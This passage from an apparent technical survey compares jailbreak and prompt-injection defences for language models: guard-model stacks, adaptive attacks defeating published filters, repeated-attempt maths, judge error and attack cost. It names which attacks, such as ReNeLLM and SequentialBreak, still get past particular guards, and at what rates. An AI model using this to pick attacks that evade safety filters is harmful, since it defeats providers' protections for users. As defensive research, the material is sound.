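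Blocking an agent's final answer after a check does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or saving a poisoned record. MINJA's planted records remained in memory and the agent retrieved them in every test, with or without a defence. A company may be able to accept this limitation if its agent only drafts text for a person to read, but not if the agent can spend money or change files.

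Self-Eval's extra delay brought little improvement over faster defences. Under TRACE, Erase-and-Check, which repeatedly deletes parts of the prompt and tests what remains, had an ASR of 1.9% with a delay of 130 seconds. The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, so 1.9 points is one task. Self-Eval therefore prevented one more harmful answer than Erase-and-Check but took six minutes longer per task. Under MINJA, Self-Reminder reduced the ASR to 5.8% with no added delay. Neither Erase-and-Check nor Self-Reminder made planning or memory much safer.

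On single XSTest questions, Self-Eval added less than a second. The delay grows in an agent because the agent calls its model many times to plan, pick a tool, interpret the result, verify its work and sometimes write to other agents. A defence attached to the model runs at every call. Suppose an agent makes eight calls of two seconds each. A self-check as long as the original call raises the total from 16 seconds to 32, and SmoothLLM with five copies raises it to 80 if the copies run one after another. Later calls also tend to include the history of earlier ones, so the text to check gets longer as the task goes on. The operator could check only the final answer, which would add two seconds but leave the other seven calls unguarded.

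Wrongful refusals add up in the same way. If a defence wrongly stops 5% of harmless steps, independently of each other, the agent finishes 0.95⁸ = 66% of harmless eight-step tasks. A wrongful refusal rate that is acceptable for a chat service may therefore be too high for an agent.

For agents that can use tools, checking actions may take less compute than checking text. Mia and colleagues describe Progent, which lists the tools and arguments a task permits and uses fixed rules to check each call against that list, so the check doesn't need a language model. It would stop an unauthorised bank transfer however persuasive the jailbreak was, but it wouldn't stop an agent from writing out harmful instructions.

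## Combining filters for three kinds of deployment

Self-reminders and self-checks rely on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. With a guard model in place, an attacker whose prompt works on the chatbot must also get it past the guard. A company can run several guards at once on prompts, answers or both, but each one takes memory or time and blocks some harmless requests. Luo and Han tested which combinations are worth having and recommended one each for deployments that prioritise security, helpfulness or low memory use.

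### How the guard models work

Meta's Prompt Guard is the smallest of the common guards, with 86 million parameters. It reads only the prompt and labels it. Meta trained it to spot jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker slips into the model's input. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of guard models and similar filters, describes Prompt Guard as a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa, an older language model that classifies text but does not write it.

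Most of the other guards are full language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama Guard labels a text safe or unsafe and names the type of hazard in unsafe text. WildGuard returns three verdicts at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. GuardReasoner is slow because it writes an analysis of the possible harm before giving a verdict.

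The same guard behaves differently on prompts and on answers. A filter on prompts has to judge a question about overdoses by its wording, while a filter on answers can also check whether the reply contains first-aid advice or a lethal dose. When Wang and colleagues ran WildGuard on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, it blocked more than 10% as an input guard and fewer than 5% as an output guard. Luo and Han found the same pattern with different measures. In their tests, WildGuard cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 79.9% and the win rate by 9.6% as an input guard, compared with 70.8% and 6.8% as an output guard.

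An output guard has to wait for the answer, so a service that shows text as the model writes it would have to hold it back until the check is over. An input guard can stop a bad request before the main model does any work.

### Narrowing 19 attacks and 15 defences

Luo and Han had far too many attacks and defences to test every combination, so they narrowed the field in four steps. They first sorted the 19 attacks into five groups, ran them on six undefended models and kept the most effective. Within a group, every attack had the same query budget. It was 5 attempts per goal for attacks that dictate the style of the answer or give the model a persona, 15 for attacks developed on open models, 36 for disguises and 80 for prompts written by another language model. They calculated

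ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ_d max_{n,v} I(d, n, v)

where D is a set of 100 harmful goals, v numbers the variants of an attack, n numbers the repetitions, and I is 1 if the judge marks that attempt on goal d as a success and 0 otherwise. MultiJail, which translates requests into nine languages, gets four repetitions per language out of its 36 attempts. SequentialBreak, which hides a request in a series of harmless ones, has three templates and gets twelve repetitions of each.

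Five attacks went through to the later steps:

- Adaptive combines a fixed template with a string of characters tuned on another model.
- DSN adds strings tuned to suppress refusals.
- Refusal Suppression forbids the usual phrases of a refusal.
- SequentialBreak represents the disguises.
- ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and embed it in a harmless-looking scenario.

Luo and Han dropped the persona attacks because newer models resist them. On GPT-4o, the best of the three never succeeded, while plain harmful requests succeeded for 7% of goals.

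The second step measured what each defence does to ordinary answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The measure was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate:

W = 100 × mean over x of σ( q + 0 + h(x) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here q is the quality of the tested model relative to the reference model, h(x) adjusts for the difficulty of instruction x, and the zero replaces the term for answer length. A refusal nearly always loses to a proper answer, so the percentage fall in win rate is roughly the share of ordinary instructions that a filter blocks. Luo and Han kept the four single defences with the smallest average loss, then the four best pairs, and so on.

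In the third step, they ran the five attacks against the surviving defences at each stage, and in the fourth they combined the best defences from different stages. They measured attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models on which attacks succeed often enough to show differences between defences.

Prompt-based defences did badly in the third step. Self-Reminder cut the average ASR by four fifths in the test by Mia and colleagues, but by only 18.1% here, and the best combination of prompts cut it by only 30.5%. The models and attacks differ, but reminders also become less effective when an attack is repeated. With Self-Reminder on Vicuna, one run through DSN's five strings succeeded for 35% of goals, and three runs for 59%.

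### Why filters add up better than their costs do

Luo and Han block a request as soon as any one guard flags it. If k guards made their decisions independently, and guard i blocked a given kind of request with probability pᵢ, then

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Blocking a request when any guard flags it raises both safety and over-refusal. Three independent guards that each stop 60% of attacks and 4% of harmless requests would together stop 94% of attacks and 11.5% of harmless requests, nearly triple the over-refusal rate of a single guard.

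The measured costs rise much more slowly.

| Combination | Separate win-rate losses, added up | Loss when combined | ASR reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on prompts | 10.4% | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 10.9% | 7.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on answers | 19.2% | 8.9% | 86.7% |
| Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts, then Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 14.4% | 7.8% | 94.6% |

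(The last row adds the losses of the two pairs. Gpt-oss-safeguard is a 20-billion-parameter guard from OpenAI.)

The guards mostly block the same ordinary instructions. On GPT-4o, the win rate was 76.4% with Llama Guard, 72.6% with WildGuard and 72.6% with both, so adding Llama Guard to WildGuard caused no measurable further loss. The win rate was 71.4% with GuardReasoner alone and did not change when three more output guards were added.

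Prompt Guard and WildGuard often miss different attacks. SequentialBreak on Vicuna succeeded for 57% of goals with Prompt Guard and 23% with WildGuard. If the two guards failed independently, the attack would get past both for about 13% of goals, but it did so for 9%. A second guard is therefore worth adding when it was built differently from the first, since it catches new attacks and the harmless requests it wrongly flags are mostly ones the first guard already flags.

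Changes to the prompt don't follow this pattern, because they alter every answer instead of blocking a few. Used alone, the in-context defence lowered the win rate by 1.5% and Self-Reminder lowered it by 6.7%. Together they lowered it by 9.7% or 13.9%, depending on which came first.

### The three recommended stacks

The table gives the three recommendations. The column for the most successful attack shows the highest ASR that any of the five attacks reached on either older model.

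| Priority | On prompts | Added to the prompt | On answers | ASR reduction | Most successful attack | Win-rate change | Extra parameters | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | 7% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Nothing | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 94.6% | 20% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
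| Efficiency | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | Nothing | Nothing | 86.7% | 57% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The efficiency stack's only advantage is that it saves memory and time. It loses more win rate than either of the larger stacks. Although it averages 86.7% and stopped Adaptive and Refusal Suppression completely, ReNeLLM still succeeded for 43% of goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. An attacker who tries several methods would soon find that weakness.

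Going from the utility stack to the security stack cuts the remaining attack success rate (ASR) from 5.4% of its original level to 2.6%. Nearly all of this gain comes from blocking SequentialBreak, whose ASR fell from 20% to 5% on Vicuna and from 16% to 6% on GPT-3.5. Most of the extra delay comes from GuardReasoner. Without it, the security stack still cut ASR by 96.7% and answered as fast as the undefended model. A chat service that wants strong protection but cannot add two seconds to every answer should start with this version, which Luo and Han tested but did not recommend.

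In that test, removing GuardReasoner raised the win-rate loss from 9.2% to 10.2%. Removing a filter should not make answers worse, so differences of about a point are probably noise, and the three stacks are closer in helpfulness than their labels imply. The gap between 96.7% and 97.4% in ASR reduction is no more reliable, because the judge model agreed with human labels on 90% of the sampled answers from defended models and 82% of those from undefended ones.

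The delay figures also need some care. Luo and Han timed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions, using one H100 graphics card. The efficiency stack was slightly faster than no defence, partly because it blocked some of these ordinary requests and the model spent no time answering them.

At two bytes per parameter, a common size, the security stack needs about 86 GB of memory, more than five times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model it might protect. The published totals count WildGuard twice when it checks both prompts and answers, although one loaded copy can do both jobs. The most protective combination in the study puts Prompt Guard and WildGuard on prompts, adds Self-Reminder, and uses the security stack's three guards on answers. It cut ASR by 98.2% but also cut win rate by 14.3%. Its listed size is 30.1 billion parameters, but loading WildGuard only once reduces that to 23.1 billion,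 little more than half of what the security stack needs.

### Choosing a filter under two limits

Suppose a company will give up at most 8% of its win rate and has room for guards with 10 billion parameters in total. All three recommended stacks break one of these limits. Among the single-stage results, seven options fit:

| Option | ASR reduction | Win-rate change | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
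| WildGuard on answers | 70.8% | −6.8% | 7 billion |
| Llama Guard on answers | 67.0% | −4.1% | 8 billion |
| Prompt Guard on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% | 0.09 billion |
| Self-Reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | None |
| XGuard, a reasoning guard, on answers | 15.8% | −7.4% | 8 billion |
| In-context defence | 12.1% | −1.5% | None |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, a tuned string added to the prompt | 2.1% | −7.1% | None |

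WildGuard on answers gives the largest average reduction. The next table shows how that choice changes when the company moves one of its limits.

| Win-rate loss allowed | Parameters allowed | Best tested option | ASR reduction | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 billion | WildGuard on answers | 70.8% | 65% |
| 8% | 15 billion | Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | 56% |
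| 8% | 36 billion | Utility stack | 94.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 10 billion | Efficiency stack | 86.7% | 57% |
| 5% | 10 billion | Llama Guard on answers | 67.0% | 97% |
| 8% | 1 billion | Prompt Guard on prompts | 54.0% | 96% |

The memory limit weakens this company's defence more than its other constraints do. Five billion more parameters would raise the average reduction by 13 points, and 26 billion more would raise it by 24 points and bring the most successful attack down to 20%. If the company instead accepts a 10% loss of win rate, it gains 16 points without new hardware, but ReNeLLM still succeeds on more than half of the goals on GPT-3.5.

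Under a tighter limit on win rate, Llama Guard on answers is not enough on its own if any determined attacker is likely. Its average is only four points below WildGuard's, but SequentialBreak succeeded against it for 97% of goals.

Using Prompt Guard on prompts and Llama Guard on answers is probably a better choice under the original limits, though Luo and Han never ran this combination. Together the two guards have 8.1 billion parameters. Because a request has to pass both, each attack should succeed no more often against the pair than against the more effective guard for that attack. Taking the lower of the two ASRs for each attack and model gives an average reduction of about 77%, and the most successful attack reaches 59%. The win-rate loss should be at most 4.9%, the sum of the two separate losses. The pair would then beat WildGuard alone on both safety and helpfulness.

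Luo and Han did not test the pair because they picked the best options at each stage before combining stages, and Prompt Guard alone was not among them. They acknowledge that two unremarkable defences may work well together. The estimate still needs a test, partly because one of their results contradicts the rule behind it. Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard together stopped every Adaptive attack, but the attack succeeded for 3% of goals after Luo and Han added output guards. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since Prompt Guard alone had also blocked the attack every time. Something else may have changed between the runs.

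### Results on two newer models

The main recommendations combine safety figures from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with helpfulness figures from three other models, so no single model in the study had both a 97.4% reduction in ASR and a 9.2% loss of win rate. Luo and Han therefore repeated all the measurements on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, which overlaps little with the first collection.

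| Model and stack | ASR reduction | Most successful attack | Win-rate change | Safe XSTest questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no defence | | 74.0% | | 0% |
| Security | 100.0% | 0.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Utility | 92.3% | 1.0% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Efficiency | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no defence | | 99.5% | | 0% |
| Security | 96.3% | 16.5% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
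| Utility | 96.1% | 13.0% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Efficiency | 84.8% | 57.0% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The stacks transferred well, and the two larger ones reduced win rate less than they had on the earlier models. Luo and Han think GPT-5.4-mini's win rate rose with the security stack because Self-Reminder led the model to write clearer answers.

The average reduction in ASR is misleading on GPT-5.4-mini, where it differs by only two points between the utility and efficiency stacks. DSN succeeded for only 2% of goals on the undefended model, so when the utility stack cut this to 0.5%, the 75% reduction pulled its average down. The five remaining ASRs average 0.3% with the utility stack and 4.4% with the efficiency stack. On a model that already resists most attacks, a provider should compare the remaining ASRs directly.

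The two larger stacks rejected 18 to 20 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, and the efficiency stack rejected three. Prompt Guard and WildGuard appear in all three stacks, although WildGuard checks answers in the larger ones. The extra rejections therefore probably come from gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard. A provider whose users ask alarming but harmless questions could remove each of these from the utility stack in turn to see which is responsible.

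The efficiency stack, by contrast, blocks almost none of XSTest's safe questions but loses 6% to 10% of the win rate on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions. WildGuard seems to block a kind of AlpacaEval instruction that XSTest doesn't include. Some of those instructions may deserve a refusal, so anyone planning to use this stack should read the blocked ones before treating the whole loss as damage.

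### Rankings that average everything

Wang and colleagues compare filters on security, efficiency and utility too, but combine the results into one score. They ran 13 filter set-ups on Llama 3 8B against nine attacks and measured ASR, added delay, added memory, the share of attack prompts or harmful answers that the filter itself lets through, and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts blocked. They rescaled each measure to between 0 and 1 and averaged them.

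The filter's own pass rate is useful alongside the attack success rate (ASR). Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali, but only 4.4% of them succeeded, because Llama 3 refused or gave little help with the rest. A provider that used the same filter with a model that complies more readily would lose that protection.

The combined score is much less useful.

| Set-up on Llama 3 8B | Rank out of 13 | Average ASR |
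|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 23.7% |
| Prompt Guard on prompts | 1 | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 2 | 22.5% |
| WildGuard on answers | 4 | 15.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 6 | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 13 | 13.5% |

Llama Guard came second although it lowered the average ASR by barely a point, and GuardReasoner came last although it had the lowest ASR. Llama Guard is quick and rarely blocks harmless prompts, and in the score these merits make up for its failure to stop attacks. Setting limits, as in the worked choice above, avoids this because a filter that misses the required ASR is rejected however fast it runs. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the right filter depends on the deployment.

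Llama Guard's weak result conflicts with the 67% reduction that Luo and Han report. Wang and colleagues used an older version built on Llama 2 7B, while Luo and Han used Llama Guard 3. The attacks, protected models and judges also differ, so the better result can't be attributed to the newer version alone.

The guardrail study also tested attacks through conversation, which can spread a harmful request over messages that each look innocent. Luo and Han did not test these, so the 97.4% in their main result does not cover them. X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adjust it as they go, succeeded for 91% of goals on the undefended model. With a guard model in place, it succeeded for 91% to 97%, depending on the guard model. Only Gradient Cuff made much difference, lowering the rate to 64%. It examines the protected model's gradients, the numbers that developers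 use in training, so it needs access to the weights.

Luo and Han also chose their five attacks using tests on undefended models. This choice strongly affected the results. ReNeLLM succeeded against the efficiency stack, but the stack would have looked nearly perfect if they had kept only the template attacks that Prompt Guard recognises. They reasonably argue that picking attacks to beat particular defences would have biased the comparison another way. Still, an attacker who knows which guards are running can pick the attack most likely to get past them.

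### Does Prompt Guard block everything?

All three recommended stacks include Prompt Guard because it is tiny and lowers the win rate by only 0.8%. But it rejected every safe XSTest question with both models that Mia and colleagues tested. If it usually did this, all three stacks would be useless.

The choice of test questions can't explain the conflict. Luo and Han also used XSTest's 250 safe questions. The efficiency stack, which contains Prompt Guard, rejected three of them, but would have rejected them all if Prompt Guard blocked everything.

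The evidence is against the version being the cause, although that is a more plausible explanation. Luo and Han used Prompt Guard 2, and Wang and colleagues used the original. The original also did well on false alarms, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the best filter in the study and 0 is one that blocked 22.1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. If the best filter blocked almost none, the original Prompt Guard blocked roughly 2% to 3%. Neither version came near 100% in these two studies.

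The remaining possible cause is the installation. An overall accuracy of 44.4% (200 out of 450) is exactly what a program gets if it blocks all of XSTest's prompts, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe. A threshold set at the wrong end, or code that treats the label for harmless text as an alarm, would have this effect. The response times are also strange, because a filter that rejects a prompt before the model runs should return a refusal almost at once. The Qwen model's final answer took 62 seconds on average with Prompt Guard and 63 seconds without it, although the log shows no reasoning tokens for the guarded runs. Perhaps the model answered every question and the program then discarded its answers.

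None of this identifies the fault, but it suggests that the 100% figure is specific to one set-up. The other two studies are a better basis for a decision, and they show that Prompt Guard has a narrow use. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it stopped all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates human-written templates. But it let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, and more than 99% of those from the multi-turn attack ActorAttack. Prompt Guard is cheap protection against templates that people copy and paste, but a provider needs another guard behind it for attacks in ordinary prose.

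## Retesting defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the results so far come from attacks that researchers fixed in advance, but a real attacker whose first prompt fails can look at the refusal and try something else. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set shows that a defence stops those particular prompts, which its developers may have trained it on. It is weak evidence that the defence will stop new prompts written to get past it.

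Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. They used automated methods and, for eight of the defences, a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported an attack success rate near zero.

| Kind of defence | What it does | Defences tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
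|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Runs a separate detector | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

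Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but it failed in every case when retested against adaptive attackers.

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in a calendar entry. None of the twelve was a guard like WildGuard, which checks whether a finished answer is harmful, so the table has no figure for the output filters in Luo and Han's stacks. But Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past several filters combined, which is a reason to doubt that stacking alone would make those output filters robust.

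Their results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro working as an agent, show what each defence cost as well.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | User tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
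| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack but perform poorly against the search. PIGuard held up best, but the agent finished barely half as many tasks with it as without it, and a version tuned to block fewer harmless inputs might be no more robust than the other defences.

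The fixed attack never succeeded against another model, GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it was useless for testing the defences there. A vendor could have reported an ASR of 0% for a product that had no effect.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make a model no more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. The search's results vary a good deal from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search to succeed on GPT-5 Mini too. Still, a firm already using this model has little reason to omit a defence that costs it almost nothing.

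The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide, and it had up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. However, the automated results overstate the defences' strength. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human participants tried, the search succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants taken together in all of them.

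### What repetition does to a small success rate

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. If a defence cuts p to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% after 100 attempts but is still 63% after 1,000. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a small one for someone using a script.

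The formula fails on real test sets because some goals are much harder than others. If half the goals have a 2% chance of being broken on each attempt and the other half cannot be broken, the average is still 1%. But 100 attempts per goal break only 43% of the goals, and even unlimited attempts cannot break more than half.

Attempts that share a wording are not independent either. Suppose one wording in ten has a 10% chance of success per answer and the rest never work, so the average is again 1%. With a query budget of 100, an attacker who tries 100 wordings once each succeeds with probability 63%, while an attacker who tries one wording 100 times succeeds with probability only 10%, because nine wordings in ten never work.

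Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, builds both kinds of variation into a model of attacks that randomly alter a request. With N altered versions of each request and M answers to each version,

ASR(N, M) = mean over goals of { 1 − [ mean over versions of (1 − p)ᴹ ]ᴺ }

where p now depends on the goal and the version. Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and used results from up to 100 versions per request to predict those for 10,000.

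Earlier researchers modelled the share of unbroken goals as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. Biroli found that the factor grows as attempts increase. A provider who extends the power law from a small test would therefore overestimate how many goals remain unbroken after a large attack.

How much goals differ also matters a great deal. By Biroli's fitted values, a typical goal had about a 6% chance per attempt on Llama-3.1-8B and 5% on Gemma-2-9B, so Llama looks slightly weaker. But difficulty varies far more between goals on Llama. Putting the fitted values into the formula, about 14% of goals on Llama would survive 100 altered versions, against about 4% on Gemma. (This does not make Llama the safer model, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations for each one.)

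Biroli's model does not cover attackers who learn from each refusal. These attackers tend to succeed early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the rewriting attack TAP succeeded 477 times against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. By the third step, further rewriting added little. Attackers probably achieve the easy goals at once, leaving only the hard ones, so applying the simple formula to the first attempt's success rate would give an estimate that is far too high.

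### Judge error and unequal tests

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. The comparison of 392 attempts with one attempt fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Second, each rate must measure what it is meant to measure, which requires harmful requests and a judge that recognises success.

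The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how easily the first condition fails. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that can only block text shouldn't make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

Judge error is easier to put into numbers. Let α be the true ASR for single attempts, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then on average

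measured ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true ASR of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the judge has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first system, and t = 90% and f = 30% on the second. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true value:

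α = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (t − f)

This matters most for good defences. With t = 90% and f = 5%, a defence with a true ASR of 1% scores 5.9%, and one with a true ASR of 2% scores 6.7%. The second lets through twice as many attacks, but any ordinary test would be too noisy to detect the difference in scores.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and a tester counts a goal as broken when any of 100 answers is flagged, a model that refuses every time has an attack success rate of about 63%.

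Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judging methods gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the ASR was 100% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repetition did break the model on many requests, but some of the extra "successes" were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

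The choice of judge can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu had an ASR of 96.0% by the refusal-phrase method, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% by the language-model judge, the lowest. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from the model Vicuna, 31 had only translated the request back into English. No method was always the strictest. An attack based on fictional scenes had an ASR of 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by the language-model judge.

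The number of attempts allowed affected the results as much as the choice of judge. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional-scene attack by 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 answers per goal, while the fictional-scene attack was allowed one. When both were allowed at most five, the fictional-scene attack won by 66% to 16%. The second test also reduced the number of separate searches, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, and nobody has validated its language-model judge on this task, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the swings.

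### Measuring what an attack costs

Conventional computer security rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for language models. If an attack breaks one model on the first query and another on the tenth, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with a budget of ten queries, although the second took ten times as many queries to break.

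*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks through conversation, offers a simple way to count this:

cost per success = average effort per goal ÷ ASR

Dividing the defended model's figure by the undefended model's shows how many times more work the attacker must do for each success. In this invented example, defences D and E have the same attack success rate (ASR), but each success takes four times as much work against E as against D.

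| Invented defence | ASR | Average attempts per goal | Attempts per success | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 50% | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| E | 50% | 24 | 48 | 24 |

Protect AI and Model Armor are a real example of such a pair. Both had an adaptive ASR of 90% on Gemini, and the median attack needed 30 queries against Protect AI and 22 against Model Armor. Protect AI takes more effort to break, but eight more automated queries are trivial for an attacker, and the agent completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks with Protect AI. Model Armor is clearly the better choice, if either is worth using.

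Ehghaghi and colleagues count computing operations instead of queries, since one step of some attacks takes far more computing than one step of others. Their main measure is the average number of operations used per goal by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the goals. The PAIR attack had an ASR of 75% after ten attempts against both Tulu3-8B-DPO and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, but reaching the halfway point took about 80 trillion operations per goal for the Tulu model and 45 trillion for the Qwen model.

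A larger model uses more computing to answer any query, so a higher figure here does not necessarily mean better resistance. Tulu is twice the size of Qwen, which could account for much of the gap. The computing needed for GCG, the suffix attack, rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but the largest has about 15 times as many parameters. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra computing in each step, not from the model resisting better. Attackers will also choose whichever working method needs the least computing, so GCG's high requirement does not protect the largest Qwen2.5 model. Ready-made templates succeeded on half of the goals there with about a seventeenth of the computing that GCG needed.

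A provider may find it more useful to measure an attacker's effort in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker spends finding a universal jailbreak and checking that it is reliable. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most requests in a field of harm. Once someone has found such a prompt, though, the next user pays almost nothing. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a ready-made jailbreak from the internet counts as requiring no computation.

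*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also proposes including effort in the ASR, by counting a success for less if it took more queries. A single score is convenient, but a provider can't tell from it whether a defence stops attacks or only delays them. It is better to report success and effort separately, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

### When a beatable defence is still worth buying

Most people who try a jailbreak don't run an 800-query search. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attacks. Prompt Guard is a good example, since it catches copied templates and lowered task completion on Gemini by only two points.

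This argument is weaker if experts publish what they find. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another attack took a person about 150 minutes. Protection against casual users therefore depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks public jailbreaks.

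*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to put a value on the time gained. Its inputs are the number of people who try to cause harm, the effort each will make, and the date a universal jailbreak appears. In the simulation, the safeguards slow these people down until that date and have no effect afterwards. The simulation estimates the expected harm, which a provider can compare with the cost of the safeguards.

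Banning accounts changes the arithmetic of repetition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, and the provider detects and bans the account after a failed attempt with probability d = 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that an account succeeds before its ban is

p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = 0.01 ÷ 0.0595 ≈ 17%

Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. With bans, the attacker still needs 100 attempts on average but loses about six accounts, or about 21 if d rises to 20%. Losing that many accounts is a strong deterrent if opening each one requires a verified identity and a payment card, but a weak one if it requires only an email address.

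*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a more optimistic formula for the same problem. With these numbers, the formula gives one attacker a 0.6% chance of breaching one defence, because it assumes that the attacker fails the average number of times, 99, before succeeding. Some attackers succeed much sooner by luck, and they account for most of the 17%. The paper is still right that many attackers together can make a breach likely even when each has a small chance. Among 1,000 independent attackers with a 0.6% chance each, at least one would almost certainly succeed. So a provider can accept this risk for swear words or phishing emails, where one success does limited damage, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

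### Questions to ask about a reported ASR

A provider should get answers to these questions before it spends its safety budget on the strength of an ASR:

- Did the attackers know about the defence, and could they change their attacks after failing? If not, the figure covers copied prompts and little else.
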